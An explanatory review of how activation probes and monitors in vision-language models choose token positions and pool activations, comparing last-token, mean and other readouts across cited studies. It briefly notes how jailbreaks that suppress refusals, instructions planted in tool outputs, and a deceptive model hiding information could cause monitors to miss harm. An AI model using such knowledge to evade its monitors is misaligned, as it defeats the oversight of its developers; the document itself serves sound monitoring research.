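# Choosing token positions and pooling for probes and monitors in multimodal models

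## What a probe reads in a model that takes images and text

A probe is a small classifier that developers train on the internal activations of a neural network, leaving the network unchanged. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) traces linear probes back to work by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio on image classifiers. Today developers more often probe language models, to detect things that the model's text may not reveal, such as deception. A probe that runs during everyday use and flags inputs or outputs is one kind of monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research that informed the probes Google now runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes save money because they reuse activations that the model already computes, whereas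 checking every conversation with a second, equally capable language model could double the cost.

A probe's readout is the rule that sets which token positions the probe uses and how it combines them into a single score. Most research on probes concerns text alone, but a vision-language model (VLM) also takes images, which makes the readout harder to choose. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a door lock and types a question about it. Before the model writes a word of its answer, it has computed hundreds or thousands of vectors at each layer. A monitor has to turn them into a single decision about whether to flag the request.

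### Tokens, layers and a linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long vector of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (36 in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM from Alibaba), and each layer computes a new vector for every token. An activation is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. Kramár and colleagues take their probes' activations from a single layer near the middle of the model. With the layer fixed, the remaining choices are which tokens' activations to use and how to combine them.

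A linear probe consists of a weight vector w, with the same number of entries as an activation, and a single number b, the bias. Given an activation x, the probe computes the score w · x + b by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, adding up the products, and adding the bias. Geometrically, w is a direction and the score measures how far x lies along it. Logistic regression finds w and b by fitting them to labelled examples. A simpler method, which needs no fitting, sets w to the average activation of the harmful examples minus the average activation of the harmless ones. With either method, the monitor flags whatever scores above a threshold.

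### How an image enters the sequence

In the usual design, an image passes through three components. A vision encoder cuts it into small square patches and computes a feature vector for each. A projection layer converts these features into vectors of the length the language model uses, often merging neighbouring patches. These vectors are the image tokens, and the decoder, which is the language model itself, processes them in one sequence with the text.

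Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a small image, 96 by 192 pixels, which is split into 72 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The model pools the encoder's output in three-by-three blocks, leaving eight image tokens. Real images need far more, and Gemma 4 works with caps between 70 and 1,120 tokens per image. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes merging two-by-two blocks, with no fixed number of tokens per image.

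Some models depart from this pipeline in ways that affect what a probe reads. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no vision encoder. A single matrix multiplication turns each patch of 48 by 48 pixels into an image token, so at the decoder's input the token's vector holds little beyond raw pixels and their location. Qwen3-VL has a vision encoder but feeds the image into the decoder several times. This approach, called DeepStack, adds features from three depths of the encoder to the activations at the image positions in the decoder's first three layers.

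Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested which of these entry points the answers depend on. They recoloured an object in the copy of a photograph that went to one entry point, left the other copy unchanged, and asked the model for the object's colour. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, recolouring at the input changed 65–74% of the answers, and recolouring at the deeper entries changed none. In the original DeepStack model, recolouring changed 5% of the answers at the input and 63% at the deeper entries. A probe that reads image tokens before the last entry point may therefore miss features that the model adds later, and the architecture diagram will not show how much the answers depend on those features.

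The chat template surrounds the image and the question with special tokens that mark whose turn it is. A typical prompt starts with the system text, which contains the developer's standing instructions. It then has a marker that opens the user's turn, the image tokens, the question, a marker that closes the turn, and a short header that opens the model's turn, followed by the response. Some templates also put a start token before each image and an end token after it, as in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026). The last token of a prompt is therefore usually part of the template and has the same text in every conversation, so anything useful that a probe finds there came from other tokens.

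### What each position can contain

Information moves between tokens through attention. At each layer a token's new activation takes in a weighted mix of information from other tokens. Decoders normally use causal attention, under which a token can draw on itself and on earlier tokens but never on later ones. For a prompt with the image ahead of the question, this gives:

| Position | Can draw on | Cannot draw on |
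|---|---|---|
| System text | Earlier system text | Image, question, response |
| Image token | System text, earlier image tokens | Question, response |
| Question token | System text, whole image, earlier words of the question | Response |
| Last prompt token | Everything in the prompt | Response |
| Response token | The prompt and the response so far | The rest of the response |

The second row implies a limit on monitors. Suppose one user asks how to clean the lock in the photograph and another asks how to break it open. If the image comes first, the activations at the image positions are identical in the two conversations, so a probe that reads only those positions must give both the same score, however much data it was trained on. The activations at the last prompt token can depend on both the image and the question.

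Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, measured the effect in Qwen3-VL-8B by comparing image-token activations with those for the image shown alone. They used cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The average similarity was 0.91 when the question came after the image, and they attribute the shortfall from 1 to the system text. It fell to 0.86 when the question came before the image, and to 0.62 for the most affected patches. Adding a second copy of the question after the image did not change the image-token activations (similarity 1.000 to those with the question only in front).

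The image usually comes first because most model cards recommend it, but this order is a convention. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) gives the standard layout of Gemma 4 12B as text, then images, then audio, so the image tokens can attend to the text. Similarly, an image in the second turn of a conversation follows the question from the first.

Attention within the image also varies between models. In Qwen3-VL's decoder, an image token can attend only to the patches before it, although the vision encoder has already mixed information across the whole image. Gemma 3 and ZAYA1-VL-8B let every patch in an image attend to every other, but neither lets image tokens attend to a question that follows. Shapourian and colleagues considered allowing this but decided against it because, with several questions about one image, later answers could pick up earlier questions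 through the shared image tokens. T5Gemma 2 is an exception. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the model passes the image and prompt together through an encoder with attention in both directions, so their order no longer limits what an image token can contain.

All of this limits what a position can contain, but the position may contain less. In Inkling-Small, another model without a separate vision encoder, the accompanying text barely affected image tokens before layer 10 and affected them only slightly from there to layer 42. Distance can also matter. In Gemma 3, five of every six layers attend only to a local window, so only the sixth can carry information across a long prompt in one step.

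Abhinandan and colleagues also blocked the answer position, where the model produces its reply, from attending to chosen parts of the prompt. With the question last, blocking the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, while blocking the image did not lower it. Presumably the image's content had already reached the question tokens, and the answer position read it from there. With the question first, blocking the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, and blocking the question had no measurable effect. A probe on the last prompt token therefore reads the information the model has gathered there to predict its next word, which may not include what the monitor is meant to detect.

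### The three choices in a readout

A readout begins with a span, the set of eligible tokens. Bajwa and Poesio, whose experiments use only text, call it the detection mask. To train a deception probe, they told a model in the system text to be either honest or deceptive, then gave it the same partial statement to complete in both cases. In the example they print, only 7 of 56 tokens are eligible, all from that statement. If they had included the system text, the probe could have learned to spot the word "deceptive". For a probe of high-stakes requests, they left out the chat-template tokens, which made up 53% of a training example and diluted the average. (If those tokens carried no signal, including them would cut the gap between the two classes by about half.) In a VLM, choosing the span also means deciding whether to include image tokens. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026),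 for example, compares probes on the last image token with probes on the last token of the question.

Next comes the combining rule. For a linear probe nearly all the common rules fit one formula:

score = Σₜ aₜ (w · xₜ) + b

Here xₜ is the activation of token t, the sum runs over the span, and the weights aₜ add up to 1. The four main families differ only in how they set the weights:

- **Last-token readout:** aₜ = 1 for the final token of the span and 0 for all others.
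- **Mean pooling:** aₜ = 1/n for each of the n tokens.
- **Attention pooling:** aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σᵤ exp(q · xᵤ), where q is a second vector that the probe learns.
- **Per-token scoring:** aₜ = 1 for the token with the highest w · xₜ and 0 for all others. The windowed maximum instead puts 1/k on each token of the highest-scoring run of k consecutive tokens.

Last-token readouts and means weight tokens by a rule fixed before the conversation starts. With attention pooling or a maximum, the weights depend on the activations, so one unusual token can get most of the weight. Kramár and colleagues build larger versions that first pass each activation through a small neural network and use several sets of weights in parallel.

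The remaining choice is whether to apply the same pooling rule in training and in use, and it is easy to overlook that the two often differ. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues test is trained with mean pooling, but in use it takes the highest value of a running average of the token scores. That average gives the newest token half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. This is meant to keep a short harmful passage from being averaged out in a long prompt.

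Detection can also get worse when a probe is trained on some token positions and applied to others. In text-only experiments, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applied directions fitted at the last token to every token and kept the maximum score, which made detection worse. This is evidence against using a last-token direction at other positions, but the experiment did not test per-token scoring with directions trained on all the tokens.

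### Averaging activations or averaging scores

Mean pooling can mean averaging the activations and scoring the result, or scoring each token and averaging the scores. For a linear probe, both give the same score. For example, if two tokens have activations (4, 0) and (0, 6), and the probe has weights w = (1, −1) and no bias, the token scores are 4 and −6, which average to −1. The average activation is (2, 3), which scores 2 − 3 = −1. The two methods agree for any activations and weights because a linear probe only multiplies and adds, so averaging can come before or after. They also agree if the probe has a bias or if the activations are rescaled in the same way at every position.

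If the probe replaces negative values with zero, as the inner layers of many small neural networks do, the token scores become 4 and 0, with an average of 2. The average activation still gives −1, which becomes 0. With a threshold of 1, averaging the scores triggers an alarm but averaging the activations does not, even though the tokens and weights are the same. Converting scores to probabilities has a similar effect. The standard S-shaped function (the sigmoid) gives 0.27 for the average score of −1, but the average of the two tokens' separate probabilities is 0.49.

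Published descriptions are sometimes imprecise about whether a probe averages activations before scoring them or averages the scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes its mean probe as a score of the average activation but gives a formula for the average of the scores. The two are equal because the probe is linear. Kramár and colleagues describe one of their baselines as a neural network applied to a pooled or single-token activation, but their formula averages the network's outputs over the tokens. These are two different probes, so anyone who rebuilds the baseline has to choose one.

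Even for linear probes, the equivalence holds for scoring but not for training. A developer who fits w on single tokens, each carrying the label of its whole conversation, will generally get a different w from one who fits it on averages. Averaging scores also lets developers inspect the score of each token, a practical advantage that Bajwa and Poesio use, and a heat map can show which words raised the total.

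### Measuring a probe

Researchers mostly compare readouts by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing probes whose scores are on different scales.

A working monitor needs a threshold, and at any threshold it can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate.

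A probe with a high AUROC can still be useless as a monitor. Suppose a probe scores 1,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and ranks 20 of the harmless requests above every harmful one and the other 980 below them all. Its AUROC is 0.98. But if the operator can accept false alarms on only 1% of harmless requests, the threshold has to fall among the scores of those 20, and the probe catches no harmful requests. A second probe ranks 60 of the harmful requests above everything else and the other 40 at random. Its AUROC is only 0.80, but it catches at least 60% of the harmful requests at the same false positive rate, so it is the better choice for an operator with that limit.

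*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found mild and severe versions of this in text-only models. On a test of high-stakes requests, a monitor that combined activations with features of the visible text reached an AUROC of 0.957. At a threshold set beforehand for 5% false alarms, it detected 64% of the positive cases. Another monitor looked for signs that a tool-using agent would obey instructions an attacker had planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Part of that gap arises because the AUROC was calculated over single attempts, while the limit on false alarms applied to whole cases of ten attempts each. The 38 positive cases were also just short of the 40 that Gao had required in advance.

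The AUROC also does not depend on how rare harmful requests are. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) treats this as a strength because it allows comparison between models that make errors at different rates. But an operator cannot tell from the AUROC how many false alarms to expect. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a false positive rate of 1% means about a hundred false alarms for each harmful request, whether or not the probe catches it. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports both the AUROC and the share of positives caught at a 1% false positive rate, because this share can matter more where monitoring is costly and the stakes are high.

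## The case for reading a single token position

The simplest readout keeps one activation, which takes little memory to store and little compute to score. Its defenders usually choose the last token of the prompt, because causal attention has already brought the context together there and the model computes the first token of its response from that position.

### What the last token can hold

*VLMGuard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a detector of malicious prompts for VLMs, argues that the last token summarises the prompt most completely because it can draw on all the earlier ones. The paper predicts that earlier tokens will do worst when the harmful intent comes late, as it often does in jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

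Prottasha, Kowsher and colleagues (2026), in *Monkey Jump*, turn this argument into a theorem. Their fine-tuning method sometimes needs one vector to stand for a whole sequence, and they ask which vector holds the most information about the input. Let X be the input, T its length and hₜ the activation at position t. The mutual information I(hₜ; X) measures how much a person who knows hₜ thereby knows about X. The proof has two steps, each with its own assumption:

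1. An activation has a fixed size, so it loses some of the information in the tokens up to its position. Suppose that this loss never grows, from one position to the next, by more than the new token adds. Then I(hₜ; X) never falls along the sequence, and no single position holds more than the last.
2. The mean is computed from h₁ to h_T, so it cannot hold more information about X than those activations hold together. Suppose that the earlier activations add nothing for a person who already knows h_T, or I(h₁, …, h_T₋₁; X | h_T) = 0. Then the mean cannot hold more than h_T does alone.

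The assumption in step 2 comes close to stating the conclusion. It requires one vector of a few thousand numbers to contain all the information about the input that the model holds at possibly thousands of other positions. The assumption in step 1 can fail too, because before the first attention layer a template token has the same vector in every conversation and so contains nothing about the request. Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem is about information on the whole input, while a monitor needs one property of the input in a form that a small classifier can read. An average could contain less information overall and still make that property easier to read.

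Reading a single token position saves memory, but this matters mostly during development. At four bytes per number, an activation of 2,560 numbers takes about 10 kilobytes, so storing one for every token in a 1,000-token prompt takes about 10 megabytes. A monitor in use can average activations by keeping a running sum, which needs little extra memory.

The third reason, that the model acts on the last token's state, holds only for the first response token. The model computes that token from the final-layer activation at the last prompt token, so this activation must contain whatever affects the choice. But every later response token can attend directly to the image and the question, so information that matters only in the third sentence of a response does not have to pass through the last prompt token.

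### Five candidates for the single token

"Last token" can mean several positions in a conversation, and a monitor can also read a token in the middle of the response. The candidates differ in what they can reflect and in how early a monitor can use them:

| Token | What it can reflect | When a monitor can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Last image token | The image and any text before it | Before the response |
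| Last prompt token | The whole prompt | Before the response |
| Answer token, such as "red" in "The car is red." | The prompt and the response up to that word | During the response, once the monitor has located the word |
| Last response token | The prompt and the whole response | After the response |
| Last token of an added question | The conversation and a question about it | After extra computation |

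A monitor that has to stop a request before the model answers can read the last image token or the last prompt token, or it can add a question to the prompt. Unlike the other positions, an answer token requires a method for finding it.

### Predicting hallucinations in eight models

Kogilathota and colleagues compared probes on the last image token with probes on the last prompt token in eight VLMs, to predict whether a model's answer will be a hallucination before it writes anything. Each model answered 10,000 questions about images from six public benchmarks, and about two thirds of the questions call for a yes or a no. GPT-4 then compared the answers with the benchmarks' reference answers and marked as hallucinations those that invented objects, contradicted the reference or were completely incorrect. Its labels matched the consensus of three human annotators on 97% of a sample of 200.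 A wrong "yes" therefore counts as a hallucination, so the probes largely predict whether the model will get the question wrong.

For each model they trained small neural networks on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. One network read the mean of the vision encoder's features, taken before the projection layer. Another read the decoder's activation at the last image token, and another the activation at the last token of the query, which ends the prompt. With the decoder's final layer, the AUROCs were:

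| Model | Mean of vision-encoder features | Last image token | Last query token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.674 | 0.596 | 0.935 |
| FastVLM 7B | 0.683 | 0.703 | 0.614 |
| LLaVA-Next 8B | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.903 |
| Molmo 7B | 0.683 | 0.687 | 0.919 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.787 | 0.668 | 0.915 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.770 | 0.738 | 0.896 |
| Phi-4 5.6B | 0.617 | 0.774 | 0.903 |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 0.724 | 0.689 | 0.901 |
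| **Average** | **0.69** | **0.69** | **0.87** |

(The paper's text gives 0.89 for the last average, but the eight values in its table average 0.87.)

In seven models the last query token led by at least 0.12, but in FastVLM it did worse than the last image token at every layer tested. Kogilathota and colleagues suggest that FastVLM may integrate image and text more weakly, though they did not test this. So a developer cannot assume that the usual choice will work on a new model.

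The query token's higher score is weak evidence about pooling, because the three readouts differ in more than the choice of token. The encoder features come from an earlier stage of processing and cannot reflect the question. The last image token comes from the decoder, but it cannot reflect the question either when the image precedes it. The increase from 0.69 to 0.87 therefore mainly shows the value of including information from the question. A fair test of the last token against the mean would average activations from the same decoder layer over a span that includes the question. This experiment has no such readout.

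The data split raises another doubt. Kogilathota and colleagues split the questions at random, keeping the mix of hallucination types the same in each part, so all six benchmarks can appear in both training and test data. The models hallucinated on 47% of questions about time and video, 21% of those about knowledge and identity, and only 7% of those about attributes such as colour. A probe that detected only the kind of question, and not the model's uncertainty, would therefore beat chance.

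Two of their results suggest that this happens to some extent. In Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4, probes on the query token reached an AUROC of about 0.86 at the first decoder layer they read, where the model has done little to relate the question to the image. This was roughly nine tenths of the final layer's margin over chance. In LLaVA-Next and SmolVLM2, the same layer was at chance, presumably because the last token was template text that had not yet received information from other tokens. The AUROC within each of the eight subject areas, from 0.46 to 0.86, was also lower than the overall 0.87, which is possible only if the probes rank questions from different areas more accurately than questions from the same area.

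Leakage between areas is probably modest, since the two largest areas, with 60% of the questions, still had AUROCs of about 0.86. But each area mixes benchmarks and question formats, which a probe could also learn to recognise. The paper doesn't report results for a probe trained on the question text alone, which would show how much of the result depends on the model's activations, or for a benchmark left out of training, which would show how well the probe generalises.

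The results are also less impressive at a fixed threshold. For each model, Kogilathota and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced missed hallucinations against false alarms. At those thresholds, the query-token probes caught 57–80% of hallucinations in the seven better models, but about half of the answers they flagged were not hallucinations. For FastVLM, the probe caught 25% of hallucinations, and 85% of its flags were false alarms.

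### The last token against an average

Fang and colleagues ran a more direct comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their detector learns from unlabelled prompts. It first finds the directions along which the prompts' activations vary most and scores each prompt by how far it lies along them. It then treats the high-scoring prompts as malicious and trains a small neural network on these provisional labels. The training set had 1,281 prompts, of which six were malicious, and the test set had 1,151. They changed only the activation that represents each prompt:

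| Activation used | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Text token one third of the way through the prompt | 82.93 |
| Text token two thirds of the way through | 85.14 |
| Mean of all tokens | 87.53 |
| Last token | 91.95 |

Causal attention predicts the rise from one third to the end, which would occur even if the last token were a poor summary. The 4.4-point lead over the mean is better evidence for the last token, but it comes from one model and one pair of datasets. The last-token result varied by about 2 points over five runs, and the paper gives no such range for the mean.

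The design may also have favoured the last token. The mean covered all tokens, including those of the image, so the test does not show how an average over the question alone would do. Fang and colleagues kept the other settings fixed, including the layer, which they had presumably chosen for the last token. The mean might do better at another layer. The method also uses the chosen activation both to produce the provisional labels and to train the classifier on them, so a weaker activation hurts both steps. The gap could be smaller for a probe trained on correct labels.

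The largest gap between using the last token and averaging across tokens comes from document retrieval. In *M3DR*, Kolavi and Jain (2025) trained versions of Gemma 3 4B to turn a page image or a search query into a single vector, so that a search engine can rank pages by their similarity to the query. They measured NDCG@5, which is higher when relevant pages appear near the top of the first five results. Using the last token scored 49.3 out of 100, while averaging scored 35.9. They conclude that models of this type store a summary in the final token, and that averaging dilutes it.

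This is weak evidence about probes because the model was trained to produce vectors that match a page to its queries, so it could learn to put a summary of the page in the last token. A probe reads a frozen model that has had no such training. Retrieval also requires a vector that describes the whole page, while a monitor may need to find one dangerous sentence on it. The result shows that the last token of a VLM can carry a good summary of an image, but not whether it does so without that training.

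Text-only results are mixed. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, report that averaging activations after scaling each to the same length did substantially worse than reading the last token of a passage. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the mean did slightly better than the last token for sentiment in all three models, by 0.006 to 0.015 AUROC, but none of the differences was statistically significant. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that last-token readouts can be unstable and vary between models, whereas the mean and the maximum behaved alike. The last token was also a weak choice in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*.

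The task may explain part of the disagreement. Tillman and Mossing suggest that a model gathers the sentiment of a film review at the end of the text, so the other tokens mostly add noise. A property that isn't useful to the model later in the text may remain near the words that express it.

### Choosing a word in the answer

When a probe reads the response, the response's last token may be only a full stop. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) show how much this can matter in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*. They looked for attention heads (parallel units in a layer that move information between tokens) that specialise in one of eight functions, such as recognising objects, arithmetic or inference.

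They broke 1,409 questions about images into 5,744 simpler ones and labelled each with the function it needs. For every head and function, they trained a linear probe on the head's output while the model answers, to predict whether the question needs that function. They then almost silenced the 10% of heads with the most accurate probes by multiplying part of their computation by a small factor such as 0.001. If the probes have found the right heads, the model should fail at that function, and silencing the same number of random heads should do much less harm.

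In their main method another language model picks up to five important words from the answer, and the probe reads the average over those words. For the answer "The weight of this truck is approximately 10,000 pounds (4,536 kilograms)", it picked "weight", "approximately", "10,000", "pounds" and "4,536". They also add the average output of all heads in the layer to the probe's input. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B they compared this method with probes that read a single token, again with the layer average added. The figures for arithmetic are the percentage of answers that still passed an automatic check of their similarity to the expected text:

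| Tokens read by the probe | After silencing the selected heads | After silencing random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 95.12 | 92.68 |
| First meaningful token | 9.76 | 82.93 |
| Average over important words | 2.43 | 87.80 |

The last token identified heads that the model did not need, while a single meaningful word worked nearly as well as several. The poor result therefore came from the choice of token rather than from reading only one. The layer average also mattered, because without it even the important words failed to identify the arithmetic heads (85.37% of answers still passed). The last token is not always a poor choice. For inference, also without the layer average, silencing the heads it identified cut the score to 7.59%, compared with 79.75% for random heads.

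These percentages rest on few cases. The arithmetic figures in the table are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests the test had only 41 answers. Jiang and colleagues were also looking for parts of a model, not harmful content, but the same choice of token arises for a monitor that reads responses.

### The template-token objection and a question as the remedy

The last prompt token usually belongs to the chat template, and the model has to prepare the start of its response there, whether or not it also summarises the prompt. For instance, a probe at that position may learn to detect that the model is about to refuse rather than that the request is harmful. A jailbreak that prevents the refusal could then also cause the probe to miss the harmful request.

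Results by layer are consistent with this worry. Kogilathota and colleagues tested eight models, and only Gemma 3 gave its best query-token result at the final layer. In Llama 3.2, for example, the AUROC was 0.926 halfway through the decoder and 0.896 at the end. They suggest that late layers specialise in predicting the next token and weaken other signals. Fang and colleagues found a similar decline towards the last layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and explain it the same way. Neither group tested the explanation, but reading a middle layer is an easy precaution.

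Prompted probing goes further by changing the word the model is about to produce. Tillman and Mossing, at OpenAI, add a question after the passage they want to check, such as whether it contains violence, and ask for a "Yes" or "No". They then train a logistic regression on the activation at the last token, about three quarters of the way through the layers. The model's next word would be its answer to the question, so the preparation for that word now helps the monitor. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used a similar follow-up question in its work on deception.

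Tillman and Mossing tested the method on a version of GPT-4o, using only text. Their data were 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment and violence, about 10,000 of the model's own answers to factual questions, and about 10,000 film reviews. Probes with the added question did better than ordinary last-token probes, especially with few training examples. They also tested how well probes transferred from English to other languages, and between single messages and conversations. Among probes with the same accuracy on familiar data, the prompted ones did at least as well as ordinary ones on unfamiliar data.

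A simpler alternative is to skip the probe, ask the model the question, and compare the scores it gives to "Yes" and "No". Tillman and Mossing found this a strong baseline that needs no training data. With enough training examples, though, probes did better, and on the factual questions they detected wrong answers far better than the model's own verdict. Combining the verdict with the probe's score barely improved on the better of the two.

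Tillman and Mossing's method needs more computation than an ordinary probe because it copies the conversation into a new prompt and runs the model again, rather than reusing activations from the original conversation. Placing the question only at the end reduces the extra computation when a monitor checks for many kinds of harm, since the model processes the copied conversation once and then only a short question for each kind. A version that also announced the topic before the passage did slightly better, but it needs a full pass for every topic. For a VLM, a second pass would normally include the image tokens as well, unless the monitor could add its question directly to the original conversation and reuse the earlier computation.

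Developers who are willing to train a separate model may not need the method. Tillman and Mossing mention that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation on a larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best results on harassment and violence. They also see a danger in asking a model about its own output. A model that had learned to deceive could treat the question as a cue to hide information, and the activations at the added tokens might then mislead the probe too. Probing only the original conversation avoids giving the model that cue.

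## The case for averaging over tokens

A last-token readout works only if the model has moved the relevant information to the end of the text. Mean pooling does not depend on this, because it collects information from every position in the span. It therefore suits properties that a whole passage expresses, such as its language or tone.

### What averaging gains

The first benefit of averaging is that it reduces noise. This can be shown with a simple model in which each token's score is a signal shared by the whole passage plus random noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging n scores keeps the signal and, if the noise is independent from token to token, reduces the noise to σ/√n, a tenfold reduction for 100 tokens. Real tokens share context, so their noise is probably correlated. If every pair of tokens has correlation ρ, the noise in the average is σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n). For 100 tokens and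 ρ = 0.1, that is about a third of σ, and adding more tokens barely reduces it further. The model also assumes that every token carries the signal. If only a few do, averaging dilutes it, especially in long inputs.

Mean pooling also adds no learned parameters. An attention probe has roughly twice as many parameters as a linear probe on mean-pooled activations, so it overfits a small training set more easily.

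Finally, an average depends less on any single template token. If a developer changes the end of the chat template, a last-token probe may receive an activation unlike any in its training data. In a 200-token span, replacing the final token moves the average by only 1/200 of the difference between the old and new activations.

The language of a text is a property spread over the whole passage. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) computes steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to push it towards a given language. Vectors computed from averages over tokens worked better than vectors from the last token, which is often punctuation. This result is about steering, and a probe might not show the same difference.

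*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracked the output of harmfulness probes while Qwen3 models were writing. Readings were stable with the average or maximum over tokens, but not with the last token alone. Stability helps a monitor that has to decide when to interrupt, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. Each new token can move a running average only slightly, and a running maximum can only rise, so both would look steady even if the probe detected nothing.

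### Comparisons on text

The broadest comparison of pooling rules is by Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, which tests 19 rules on 17 concepts in three text-only models. The concepts include toxicity, politeness and academic tone, and most passages are 300 to 500 tokens long. These are the AUROCs of linear probes, averaged over all the concepts:

| Pooling rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B | Average |
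|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level average over windows | 0.780 | 0.784 | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| Mean | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| Last token | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.764 |
| Maximum | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.739 | 0.748 |

The mean beats the last token by only 0.006 on average, and it loses on Llama. Its main advantage is that its results are more consistent, varying by 0.008 between models compared with 0.026 for the last token. The differences are larger on moderately difficult concepts, where the two-level average beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. Pooling still mattered less than the method used to compute the concept's direction, as the best and worst of four such methods differed by 0.15.

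Agarwal chose each model's layer by the accuracy of mean pooling, which may have favoured averaging, although the pooling rules ranked similarly at other layers. The overall average scores also include four concepts, among them hedging and causation, with AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.41. These are clearly below chance, though Agarwal calls them near chance, probably because the negative examples for these concepts are rewritten copies of the positive ones. If a passage is in the training data and its rewrite is in the test data, the probe will tend to give the rewrite the wrong label. This would lower the score most for the pooling rule that best represents the passage.

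Other text-only results favour different rules. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested whether sentences concern environmental, social or governance matters. The last token did best on the environmental task and the maximum on the other two. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the last token did significantly better in 8 of 12 comparisons with the mean or the maximum, and never significantly worse.

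In some designs, averaging over tokens adds no information beyond the last token. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses the difference in activations between two prompts that differ only in their last token. Under causal attention, the activations at all earlier positions are identical, so they cancel. The difference between the two means therefore equals the last-token difference divided by the number of tokens, as measurements on 5,030 items confirmed. The division did some harm because it shrank the values more for long texts than for short ones, and the median length was 17–20 tokens in one dataset and about 195 in another. For one type of probe, removing the division raised the AUROC by 0.022.

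### Averaging a response of 128 tokens

The most detailed argument for averaging concerns text the model writes. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked how best to turn a response into one vector that reflects its meaning. They gave Qwen3-14B, a text-only model, the captions of 1,024 Wikipedia images and asked it to imagine each scene. The model wrote 128 tokens per caption, and the researchers took the final-layer activations at those positions, leaving out the prompt.

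To judge a readout, they compared it with DINOv2, a vision model that had processed the actual images. The test is whether captions whose vectors are similar belong to images that DINOv2 also represents as similar. It has three steps:

1. For every pair of captions i and j, compute the similarity Kᵢⱼ = uᵢ · uⱼ, where uᵢ is the pooled vector for caption i.
2. Do the same for the images, which gives Lᵢⱼ = vᵢ · vⱼ.
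3. Centre both tables of similarities and compute ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(ΣKᵢⱼ² · ΣLᵢⱼ²).

The result, called centred kernel alignment, works like a correlation. It is 1 if the two tables match up to scale and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The mean of the 128 activations scored 0.411. The best single position scored 0.291, even though Wang and colleagues picked it with hindsight. Taking the maximum of each vector entry scored 0.351, and a weighted average with weights derived from attention scored 0.293. Those weights were not trained on labels, so we can infer little about attention probes from that result.

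Wang and colleagues found the same pattern for proteins and for mathematics and science questions. They averaged the first, middle and final thirds of the response separately, and a mixture of the three averages matched the reference better than any one third did. For proteins, the model described a protein from its name, and the reference came from ESM-3, a model that had processed the protein's structure. For mathematics and science questions, the reference was the model's own representation of the correct solution.

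Averaging over prompt tokens was much less useful. It scored 0.184, no better than the best individual tokens near the end of the prompt. Wang and colleagues attribute this to causal attention, since early prompt tokens cannot reflect what comes later. The choice of layer may also explain part of the gap between prompt and response, because the team read the final layer and prompt activations did best at intermediate layers.

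The prompt average did better in a second test. For each caption, they ranked the other captions by similarity and noted where the first one with a closely related image appeared. The median rank was 7 for the mean of the response, 12 for the mean of the prompt, 19 for the prompt's last token and 39 for the response's last token. The last result is partly due to the set-up, because generation stopped after 128 tokens, often in the middle of the model's reasoning, and the last token was whatever word fell at that point (in one printed example, "Now").

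Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to different tokens holding complementary information. When they paired the captions with the wrong images, the advantage of averaging disappeared, so averaging does not raise the score automatically. But a simpler explanation is still possible: all the tokens carry the same signal and averaging removes their noise, which would also help only when captions and images match. Photographs with separate captions for different regions provide better evidence for complementary information, because a mix of the vectors for three regions matched the whole image better than any one of those vectors did.

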